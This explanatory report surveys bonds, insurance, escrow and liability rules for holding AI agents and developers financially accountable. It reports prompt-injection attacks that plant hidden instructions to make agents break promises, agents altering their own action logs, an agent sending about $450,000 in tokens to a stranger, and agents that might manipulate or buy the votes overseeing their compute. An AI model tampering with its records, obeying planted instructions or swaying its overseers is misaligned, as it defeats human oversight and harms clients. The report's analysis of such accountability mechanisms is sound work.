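Slashing doesn't punish misconduct that leaves no such proof. A validator can deliberately omit a transaction from its blocks and claim never to have received it. The validator hasn't signed contradictory messages, so it keeps its deposit.

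### Verifiable agent insurance

A client harmed by an AI agent today usually has to rely on its contract with the provider, the company that develops and runs the agent. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They propose that the provider instead post a deposit that pays clients when the agent breaks a specific promise.

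Suppose the purchasing firm promises that its agent will pay only suppliers on an approved list. The scheme would work as follows.

1. The firm writes the promise as a program that reads a log of the agent's actions and reports whether any payment went to an unlisted supplier. It registers the program, the list and a fixed payout on a blockchain, so that it can't quietly change them later.
2. The firm deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out under set conditions.
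3. As the agent works, logging software records each action, its result and any approval the client gave. After each record, the software sends the client a signed hash, a short fingerprint of the log that would no longer match if anyone changed an earlier record.
4. A client who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a small bond.
5. The firm has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the program. If the program finds a violation, the client receives the payout and gets its bond back. Otherwise the firm receives the client's bond.

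If the firm fails to produce the log, or the log doesn't match the fingerprints, the client wins. Without this rule, the firm could defeat any claim by losing the evidence.

The challenge bond discourages clients from filing false claims in the hope that the firm won't respond. If the payout is $100 and the bond is $10, a client gains on average by filing when the chance of winning is more than one in eleven. A larger bond would deter more false claims, but it would also deter honest clients who aren't sure what happened.

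The client doesn't have to show a loss to claim the payout, and it could even trick the agent into breaking the promise, for example by hiding instructions in a document. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever instructions it receives. But like any deposit forfeited to the client, the payout gives the client a reason to provoke a default.

### What the tests found

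Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI agents. In AgentDojo, agents handle email, banking and travel while attackers plant hidden instructions, and a successful attack counts as a violation. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and in ClawsBench, they do office tasks. In both, three language models judged by majority vote whether each run broke the rules.

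"Better records" in the table means that Hua and colleagues changed the software to record more. In τ³-bench, for example, they added a step in which the agent asks the customer to approve an exact action and the software records the answer.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better records | False alarms in runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
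| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51, or 5 of 51 with better records |
| All three | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%, or 7.4% with better records |

The 79.8% figure reuses AgentDojo's original results, so the whole improvement comes from τ³-bench.

### The deposit these rates imply

When honest firms sometimes lose their stake by mistake, the condition for deterrence is (q − f)S ≥ g. Using the original overall rates for q and f gives

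S ≥ g/(0.636 − 0.067) ≈ 1.8g.

With better records, the stake falls to about 1.4g, where g is the provider's gain from breaking a promise. If that gain is $1,000, the provider would need a payout of about $1,380 with better records and about $1,760 without them. The stake is the payout for one session, not the whole reserve.

The overall rates average out large differences between kinds of promise. The required stake is about 1.2g on AgentDojo alone, but on τ³-bench it is about 6.3g with the original records and 1.7g with better ones. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the runs with violations, and its promises mostly list permitted recipients, so a program can easily recognize a transfer to anyone else. The ClawsBench rate is based on only eight violations, and that count is doubtful because human reviewers found five violations in a sample of 30 runs, only one of which the three models had identified.

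The system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, but that rate applies only if a client notices a problem and files a claim. If clients file in only half of the cases the system would catch, and in half of those where it would raise a false alarm, the required stake doubles to about 3.5g. If they file in one in ten of each, it rises to about 17.6g. An outsider harmed by the agent can't file a claim unless the provider registered that person as a party to the session.

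The false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs, those in which the agent kept its promises, that the system wrongly flagged. Honest runs made up less than a third of the test but would probably be far more common in ordinary use. Suppose the agent breaks a promise in 100 of 10,000 runs. At the original rates, the system would flag about 64 of those runs and 664 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged runs would be a real violation. The verifier would run the same program and uphold a claim on every flagged run. With a $1,760 payout, an honest provider whose clients claimed every time would lose an average of $118 per run, far more than it could charge for most routine tasks.

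Some of these false alarms are avoidable. Of the 22 that occurred with better records, 15 involved permission the user had given only in conversation. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplies her address, but the program flags the email because her address isn't on its list. The other seven involved rules people could reasonably read in different ways.

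These benchmark rates probably overstate how often the system would catch deliberate cheating. The tested agents made mistakes or followed an attacker's instructions, but nobody had designed their violations to escape this program. A provider that meant to cheat would look for conduct the program doesn't check, and the detection probability could be close to zero.

### What the log can prove

Hua and colleagues provide five kinds of rule. An agent may have to get permission before a destructive action, keep its actions within a set scope, pay only approved merchants up to a limit, send data only to approved recipients, or stay under a maximum number of actions. These rules would cover some expensive mistakes. In one incident they discuss, an agent sent digital tokens that its operator valued at about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Under a spending limit, the transfer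 would have counted as a violation and the victim would have received compensation, at least up to the agreed payout.

If the purchasing firm promised to buy only from authorized dealers, an order to a second-hand broker would appear in its log. The client would still need a laboratory to inspect the instruments, because the log would not show that an authorized dealer had shipped reconditioned ones or that someone had relabeled them in the warehouse. Even with better records, the system missed 81 τ³-bench runs in which it would have had to judge whether the agent's statements to a customer had any basis in the conversation or its data.

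Some tools also reveal too little about what an agent has done. An agent with command-line access can delete thousands of files with one short command. A promise could require the user to approve the exact command, but the log wouldn't show which files the command deleted.

Investigators have found AI agents altering their own records, so an agent's account of what it did is poor evidence. The signed fingerprints make such changes detectable. Hua and colleagues tested this with two claims about an action that broke a promise. In both, the provider had deleted the action from the log before storing the log's final fingerprint on the blockchain. The client won only when there was also a fingerprint of the log from before the deletion. The payouts were worth much less than a cent, so the test shows that the procedure works but not how people would behave with real money at stake.

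Fingerprints can't correct a log that was false or incomplete from the start. The scheme assumes that the provider installs the logging software faithfully everywhere the agent can act, and that the agent can't change the software or fake an approval. A dishonest provider could send the fraudulent order through a second agent that keeps no log. The scheme is therefore better suited to an honest provider with an unreliable agent than to a dishonest one. An outside inspector could reduce this risk by checking how the agent connects to its tools and bank accounts.

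### Reserves that run out

In Hua and colleagues' example, a provider promises a payout of 0.1 ether per claim and deposits a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten claims. If the agent breaks its promise to 1,000 clients, the other 990 have to wait for somebody to add money, which may never happen. The provider loses at most 1 ether however many clients it cheats, much like a freight broker whose $75,000 of security has to cover every unpaid trucker. Each client can collect only once per session for each promise, so repeating a violation within a session costs the provider nothing more.

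A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise could recover its own deposit by posing as a client, triggering the violation and claiming the reserve before its real clients do. Hua and colleagues reply that anyone can see when the reserve is empty, so this would work only once and would ruin the provider's reputation. That would do little to deter a provider that can start again under a new name.

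Logging costs less than a cent per session and takes less than a tenth of a second per action. The main cost is the money held in the reserve. Hua and colleagues suggest that restaking could make reserves more efficient, but it would also make a shortage more likely if several services failed together.

### Escrow with an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling payments to AI agents. When a client risks only the fee, for example by ordering a report, the fee goes into escrow, and the agent's provider receives it after an evaluator approves the work. When the agent also needs the client's money to do the job, escrowing the fee doesn't protect that money, so the standard adds an underwriter who can insure it.

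In their example, a client wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow. The underwriter charges the client a 20-cent premium and asks the provider to post $1 as collateral. The agent receives the $10 only after these steps. If the evaluator approves the exchange, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If a covered failure loses the whole $10, the client gets its fee back and the underwriter reimburses the $10, up to the agreed limit. The underwriter then recovers $1 from the collateral. A client can also go ahead without cover by expressly accepting the risk.

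This protects the client much better than it deters the provider. A provider that kept the $10 would forfeit $1 and lose a $2 fee, so it would come out ahead even if detection were certain. A surety would demand repayment from the firm and often from its owners, but the standard's settlement steps don't include such a demand.

*Quantifying Trust* tests the arrangement in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The underwriter demands collateral equal to a fraction of the client's money,

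1/(1 + e^(−s(p − m))),

where p is the estimated chance of failure, m is the chance at which the underwriter demands half the money as collateral, and s controls how sharply the demand rises around that point. The premium is p times the money that the collateral doesn't cover, plus a markup. For a $100 job with m = 0.2, s = 10 and no markup, the formulas give these amounts.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral from the provider | Premium from the client |
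|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18 | $4.09 |
| 15% | $38 | $9.34 |
| 30% | $73 | $8.07 |

The premium is lower at 30% than at 15% because the provider's collateral covers more of the loss.

With no markup, clients wanted cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10% markup kept it solvent. With a 100% markup, clients wanted cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that failed to recognize any risk was the most popular because its premiums were so low, and it suffered by far the largest losses.

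The simulation doesn't use failure rates from real agents, and its measure of clients' losses leaves out the premiums they paid. It also gives little evidence about whether collateral improves conduct, because each provider's chance of failure stays the same however much it posts. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the markup, because providers more often refused to post large amounts of collateral and some of the riskiest jobs never went ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors work for t54.ai, the company that hosts the standard's code.

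### Draft standards on Ethereum

Developers are also writing common rules so that agents built by different companies can deal with each other. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in November 2026, describes an escrow contract for agents' work. The client deposits the price and names an evaluator. Once the provider submits its work, the evaluator alone decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client, and nobody can appeal. The client may name itself as evaluator, which lets it reject good work and take its money back. The client can also get a refund if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline.

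The basic standard requires no deposit from the provider, so an agent that handles a client's money can gain by disappearing with it. In one of the standard's own examples, a client pays an agent to convert one digital currency into another, and an optional add-on sends the agent the money to convert as soon as the client funds the job. Suppose the client sends $1,000 and a $5 fee. If the agent disappears, escrow returns the $5, but the agent keeps the $1,000. To remove that gain, the add-on would have to require a deposit of at least $1,000 from the agent.

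Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and suggest reputation or deposits as a safeguard for valuable jobs. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed confiscating bad evaluators' deposits and choosing evaluators partly at random, so that a client couldn't pick a friend. The participant noted that an evaluator has to lose more than it could gain from corruption, which is the basic condition for a bond to deter misconduct when detection is certain.

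Actual use described in the *ERC-8183* discussion is much more modest. An evaluation service running on a test network required no deposits while it prepared for an outside audit. A trial job had a budget of one USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar.

A companion draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), *ERC-8004*, defines public registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. A checker might post a deposit and rerun the agent's task, but the standard leaves deposits and slashing to whoever runs the checking service. RNWY, a company that publishes trust scores for agents, says that the registries have been live since January 2026 and that more than 150,000 agents have registered. Registration doesn't require a deposit, so this figure doesn't show how many agents have anything at stake.

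A fuller version of the draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that fake clients can also inflate an agent's reputation. That version requires an agent to authorize clients before they can leave feedback, which limits spam but may let a dishonest agent exclude its critics. An owner can also transfer an agent's identity and its record to someone else. An organization with a bad record could register again or take over a better name. As with A-corps, only a substantial deposit for each new identity would discourage this.

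### Bonds tied to computing power

An organization gains less by taking a new name if its computers won't run without permission. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose giving a deployed agent a limited computing budget through a signed license that its chips check before running. The license expires after a set period, and people affected by the agent decide whether to renew it. The company running the agent would also post a "burnable" liability bond. In blockchain terms, burning money means destroying it instead of paying it to anyone.

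People support or oppose renewal by contributing a special currency. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each side's total, which gives more weight to broad support than to wealth. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each count as (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 counts as 36. The agent gets more computing power as net support grows, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

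The threat of losing this budget is like that of losing a license to operate, but the loss would directly affect the agent's ability to pursue its goals. The threat works best when the people deciding can judge the agent's conduct. Clients of a security firm that skips its inspections might vote to renew because they have noticed nothing wrong. Chandra and colleagues expect people to judge an agent partly by its record and partly by the size of the company's bond, since a large bond suggests confidence.

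A company that accepted these controls would have its liability capped while it stayed within the authorized limits. The cap might persuade companies to take part, but it would also reduce what they could lose, so the bond would have to be larger to deter the same misconduct. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme. They think the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on its budget. An agent that earns money for its clients could try to buy votes, and a persuasive agent might win them without paying.

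## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared liability as substitutes

No single company could post a bond large enough for the worst harms that AI might cause. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares them to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which may have cost the United States $16 trillion. Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared liability would all bring in other people's money, which helps victims. But a firm that has passed its losses to others has less reason to prevent them.

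### How insurance changes the stake

Suppose the purchasing firm insures its $40 million stake and pays only the first $2 million of any loss, the deductible. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, its average loss from swapping the instruments falls from $10 million to $0.5 million, so it would cheat. If the insurer raised the firm's premium by $1.9 million a year after a claim, the firm would again stand to lose the other $38 million, at 5% interest, but only if it stayed in business and kept buying insurance. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which keeps the firm's full stake at risk but leaves the client without the insurer's money.

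Insurers do cover accidents, and the right policy can strengthen a firm's incentive to prevent them. Suppose an AI developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. A safety program costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $50 million of harm a year.

| Arrangement | What the program saves the developer each year | Does the developer run it? |
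|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |
| The same, with a $1 billion deductible | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium equal to the average loss | $50 million | Yes |

Without insurance, the developer ignores most of the harm because it can lose only $1 billion. A premium that follows the risk makes it pay for the whole harm in yearly installments. To have the same effect on the decision, a deductible would have to be $4 billion, which is more than the developer owns. The insurer could also refuse to cover developers that don't run the program. Either way, the insurer has to be able to tell a real safety program from a superficial one.

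### When insurers reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive insured parties have to take care. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

Insurance can help only if firms would otherwise take too little care. Trout expects it to help least with ordinary product failures, since a developer whose chatbot invents facts already loses customers, and most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Competing developers gain little from preventing such catastrophes, rivals can copy safety research that one developer paid for, and founders may be overconfident.

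The insurer must also have the means and the motive to reduce losses. Trout expects this to work best when a specialized insurer covers a few large firms and faces little competition. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that charges less. But a dominant insurer may prefer low industry standards if courts judge negligence by what other firms do. Trout therefore favors strict liability, which doesn't depend on those standards.

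Insurers have a mixed record with unfamiliar risks. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price risks well once they recognize them. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the worst accident may be one that nobody has anticipated.

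### Which AI developers could pay

Trout tested developers' ability to pay against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have, and Anthropic probably couldn't have either unless investors gave it more money. OpenAI's ability to pay was uncertain, and xAI was in a stronger position because Elon Musk backed it.

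The conclusion about Anthropic is out of date, because the company's cash and short-term investments in September 2026, plus the money from its November share sale, come to about $211 billion, more than ten times the threshold in Trout's test. But a court judgment as large as the damage from Hurricane Katrina, together with the computing bills due by September 2027, would use up most of that.

OpenAI's position has probably improved too. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (October 2026), George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies could afford billions of dollars of coverage. Trout's doubts may still apply to smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, which had annualized revenue of about $30 million and $100 million respectively in mid-2025.

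Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because they care more about winning the race to build advanced AI. This is an intuition, and holding cash is different from facing a good chance of losing it. But if Trout is right, a larger stake would do little to change a developer's conduct unless it also affected the developer's position in that race.

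### What insurers offer and exclude

Older liability policies may cover AI accidents because they don't mention AI. Insurers are now adding exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). The broadest excludes generative AI claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

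By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, and in July the Verisk official who helped write the standard terms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Insurers also sell policies written for AI, but the amounts covered are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Lewin-Smith said that coverage in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose decisions the policyholder can't explain. An AI-run company that often changes models could lose its coverage without noticing.

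Before selling these policies, insurers often measure the system's error rate, which gives the buyer some reason to improve it. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls for government help to develop the market.

Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic's insurance also didn't cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A developer this rich still has its own assets at stake when it lacks insurance, but when a developer has few assets, a lack of insurance mostly means that victims go unpaid.

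### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Trout recounts that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and capped their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the layers of coverage as of July 2025.

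| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Charge on the industry | All 95 reactors in the scheme, about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, about $7.9 million each | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

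The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion, so an accident that did $100 billion of harm would leave about $84 billion unfunded. An operator with one reactor would owe about $166 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or at someone else's. It would also lose its reactor in an accident at its own plant, and that loss may deter carelessness more than the charge does. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning up.

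Only the first layer has had to pay for a major accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available.

#### Safety or subsidy

Supporters of the system point to the insurers' work on safety. American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactors and can charge more for worse ones. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the government's inspection reports and with the industry's own safety index. A 1981 study calculated that premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers were not complacent, though their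 premiums may have included a margin for uncertainty and so don't show exactly how likely they thought an accident was.

This shows that insurers can judge nuclear risk, but not that their premiums made reactors safer. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so even a 20% surcharge would cost the operator only $220,000. Government inspections and the value of the reactor probably matter more for safety.

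Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't pay for harm above it. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a very large accident, which nobody knows well. If a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the harm above the cap would average about $840,000 a year, not far below the premium. At one in 10,000, it would average $8.4 million. The system may have improved safety a little through inspections while subsidizing the risk of the largest accidents.

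### A compulsory insurer for AI

Trout would require the few leading AI developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, because that would add no outside check.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of that amount a year. Trout expects no one to voluntarily offer coverage above about $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, by threatening to make existing insurers provide the coverage jointly if no mutual is formed. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members'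 incidents and pool safety research.

With five equal members, each would bear a fifth of every loss. Each would have a much smaller stake in its own conduct than a developer able to pay for its losses has now, but would also have a reason to object when another member was careless. Good pricing would restore more of the incentive to be careful, but insurers may be able to price only obvious features such as a developer's size. Trout replies that such prices would at least discourage developers from deploying risky systems too widely.

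### Proposals for larger harms

Several proposals aim at harms that are too large or too uncertain for ordinary insurance.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | What keeps the developer careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | Developers pay fees and the government compensates victims | Fees in advance, compensation after a disaster | A fee that falls with the estimated risk |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer responsible | After a smaller accident | The damages, up to what it can pay |
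| Shared residual liability | The developer responsible, then its rivals | After a disaster | Its own assets and pressure from rivals |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, whom the developer pays each year | Investors put up the money in advance | A yearly payment that rises with its risk score |
| AI risk bonds | Investors, whom the developer pays for taking the risk | Investors put up the money in advance | The higher return investors demand for riskier systems |

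#### Government indemnity

Trout has also argued that the government should charge developers a fee for the risk of disasters it would have to pay for. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year. Because the developer pays in advance, the fee can work even for a disaster that would leave nobody able to collect.

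The fees could pay for safety research, but setting them requires an estimate of the risk, which is difficult to make. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out more common than the respondents had predicted. This is supposed to encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. But developers would still gain if they all agreed to understate the risk, and if honest experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the fee would be too.

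#### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's proposal would make a developer pay for a possible catastrophe when it causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, explains that courts have to act after the smaller accident because nobody could enforce a judgment after the catastrophe.

Suppose the same model has a one-in-100 chance each year of a $50 million accident that reveals the dangerous weakness. To make the developer bear the catastrophe's average yearly cost of $100 million, a court would have to add $10 billion ($100 million/0.01) to the damages for that accident. Anthropic could now pay this, but many smaller developers couldn't. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses compulsory liability insurance and putting part of the punitive damages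 into a safety fund.

The discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges that a developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If the developer halved the chance of the small accident this way, the court should raise the punitive damages to $20 billion. A developer that eliminated or concealed all such accidents would never pay. The proposal also fails for any catastrophe that no smaller accident precedes.

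#### Shared residual liability

Ben Gil Friedman proposes making the other leading AI developers pay whatever the responsible one couldn't. If a disaster did $100 billion of harm and the responsible developer could pay $40 billion, four equally risky rivals would owe $15 billion each. This would give them reason to watch each other and share safety tools. Each of the four would get about a quarter of the benefit of restraining a careless developer, compared with 1% in a pool of 100.

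The developer responsible for the disaster would normally have to use up its own assets first, so all of them would still be at stake. Friedman considers exceptions for a developer whose collapse would set back safety work, but these would reduce its stake. He suggests dividing the rest of the bill among its rivals by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These measures mostly reflect a developer's size, so a careful developer might owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The rivals might also be unable to pay if the disaster destroyed confidence in the whole industry.

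#### Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond receive high yearly payments for putting up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes them for AI. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and demand yearly payments of five to seven times that, or 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. This is less than 1% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, though the proposal envisages growth to $3 billion to $5 billion.

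An independent safety index would determine each developer's payment. But a perfect score that halved a $10 million payment would save only $5 million a year, which is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic. The published scores might influence developers more than payments of this size would.

The bond's terms must also define what counts as a disaster. Using a court judgment as the test is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment, but the event may not match the harm. A third option is to release the money when losses across the whole industry pass a set level. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but makes the release depend less on each developer's conduct.

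With AI risk bonds, each developer would define the events that make investors lose their money, and independent auditors would rate its safety practices. A narrower definition makes a loss less likely, so investors would accept a lower return. This contradicts the proposal's prediction that they would demand a higher return if the definition were too narrow. If safe assets pay 4% and investors care only about average returns, they need about 6.1% when the chance of losing everything is 2%, but only 5.1% when a narrower definition reduces that chance to 1%. The developer saves money and the investors are no worse off, but victims lose coverage. A regulator would therefore have to set the definition, or at least its minimum scope, on the victims' behalf.

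## Requiring AI-run organizations to post a stake

As of the end of 2026, the main laws on advanced AI rely on fines imposed after a violation. A regulator that wanted AI-run companies to put up money beforehand would have only a few precedents.

### What the law demands now

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models, and their main fines apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table compares the largest fines with the revenue of a developer at that threshold and of one with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

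| Law | Largest fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of revenue | Roughly 3% | 3%, or about $2 billion |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0015%, then 0.0044% |
| Illinois, with its main duties from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0015%, then 0.0044% |

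The state figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws; New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026); and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer earning $68 billion a year takes in about $186 million a day, so concealing a safety incident would protect up to that much revenue if it kept the developer's products on sale for one more day. A $1 million fine would hardly matter even if detection were certain, though a prosecutor might find several violations in one episode.

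Legislators had considered much larger fines. California's bill originally allowed fines of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million for a model with a computing cost of $1 billion.

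The small fines make more sense if these laws are mainly meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, then giving officials ways to check their claims. States can also sue under other laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

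None of these laws appears to make a developer post money in advance. The California and Illinois texts contain no such duty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists none in its comparison of the three states. Illinois charges large developers a yearly fee, but the fee pays for administration, and the state doesn't refund it for good conduct. The EU AI Act requires liability insurance from the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems, but not from the developers. An AI-run purchasing firm that rents its model isn't a developer, so the state fines don't apply to it.

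### Self-driving cars and electronic persons

The closest existing rule covers companies that test self-driving cars in California. *Section 38750*, a statute published by LegalFix, requires a company to have insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million before it tests on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles kept that amount when it rewrote its rules in April 2026.

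The three options put quite different amounts at stake. On the bond form issued by the California DMV (2021), the surety promises up to $5 million to the "People of the State of California", and the company has to repay whatever the surety pays out. An insured company may pay only its deductible and a higher premium. A self-insured company posts nothing. Under the 2024 text in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, it had to show audited net worth of at least $5 million over three years, which is much like the promise coal companies made to regulators before going bankrupt. The rules don't allow a cash deposit in place of a bond, although cash may be all a new company can offer.

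The amount is also the same for ten cars as for a thousand. This matters less for a rule meant to compensate crash victims than for one meant to deter fraud, since crashes are hard to hide and rarely profitable.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and critics feared that manufacturers would use the status to escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, but it still wanted compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. The Commission left this insurance requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed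 in 2022, and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Electronic personhood by itself would have given victims somebody to sue who might own nothing, so they would still have depended on the insurance.

### A posting rule for a firm with 500 clients

Suppose an AI-run procurement firm has 500 clients, and each orders $100,000 of laboratory equipment every quarter. The firm could save $20,000 on each order by supplying reconditioned instruments as new. If it instructed every copy of its purchasing agent to do this at once, it could gain $10 million in a single quarter. The following rule would make that unprofitable.

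| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who posts | The company, using money that its owner would lose |
| How much | $1 million plus $48,000 for each open order, or $25 million for 500 |
| Who holds it | A bank with no ties to the firm, which keeps the interest in the account |
| What triggers forfeiture | A laboratory finds a swapped instrument and an independent tribunal agrees |
| Who receives it | The client gets the $24,000 cost of putting the order right, and the state treasury gets the rest |
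| When the firm gets it back | Two years after its last order, if a final inspection finds nothing |

An order stays open until the quarter's inspections are complete. The bank issues a number for each order and stops issuing them when the firm has as many open orders as its deposit covers.

The rule would apply to any procurement firm with that many open orders, whether people or AI systems ran it. If it covered only AI-run firms, an owner could avoid it by hiring a person to approve whatever the system decided. The model's developer would post nothing, because it neither chooses the suppliers nor keeps the savings.

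#### The amount

Each quarter, the regulator picks 25 delivered orders at random and has a laboratory examine them. If it finds a swap, inspectors examine the other 475. At $4,000 an order, the routine checks cost $400,000 a year, or 0.2% of the firm's $200 million in sales.

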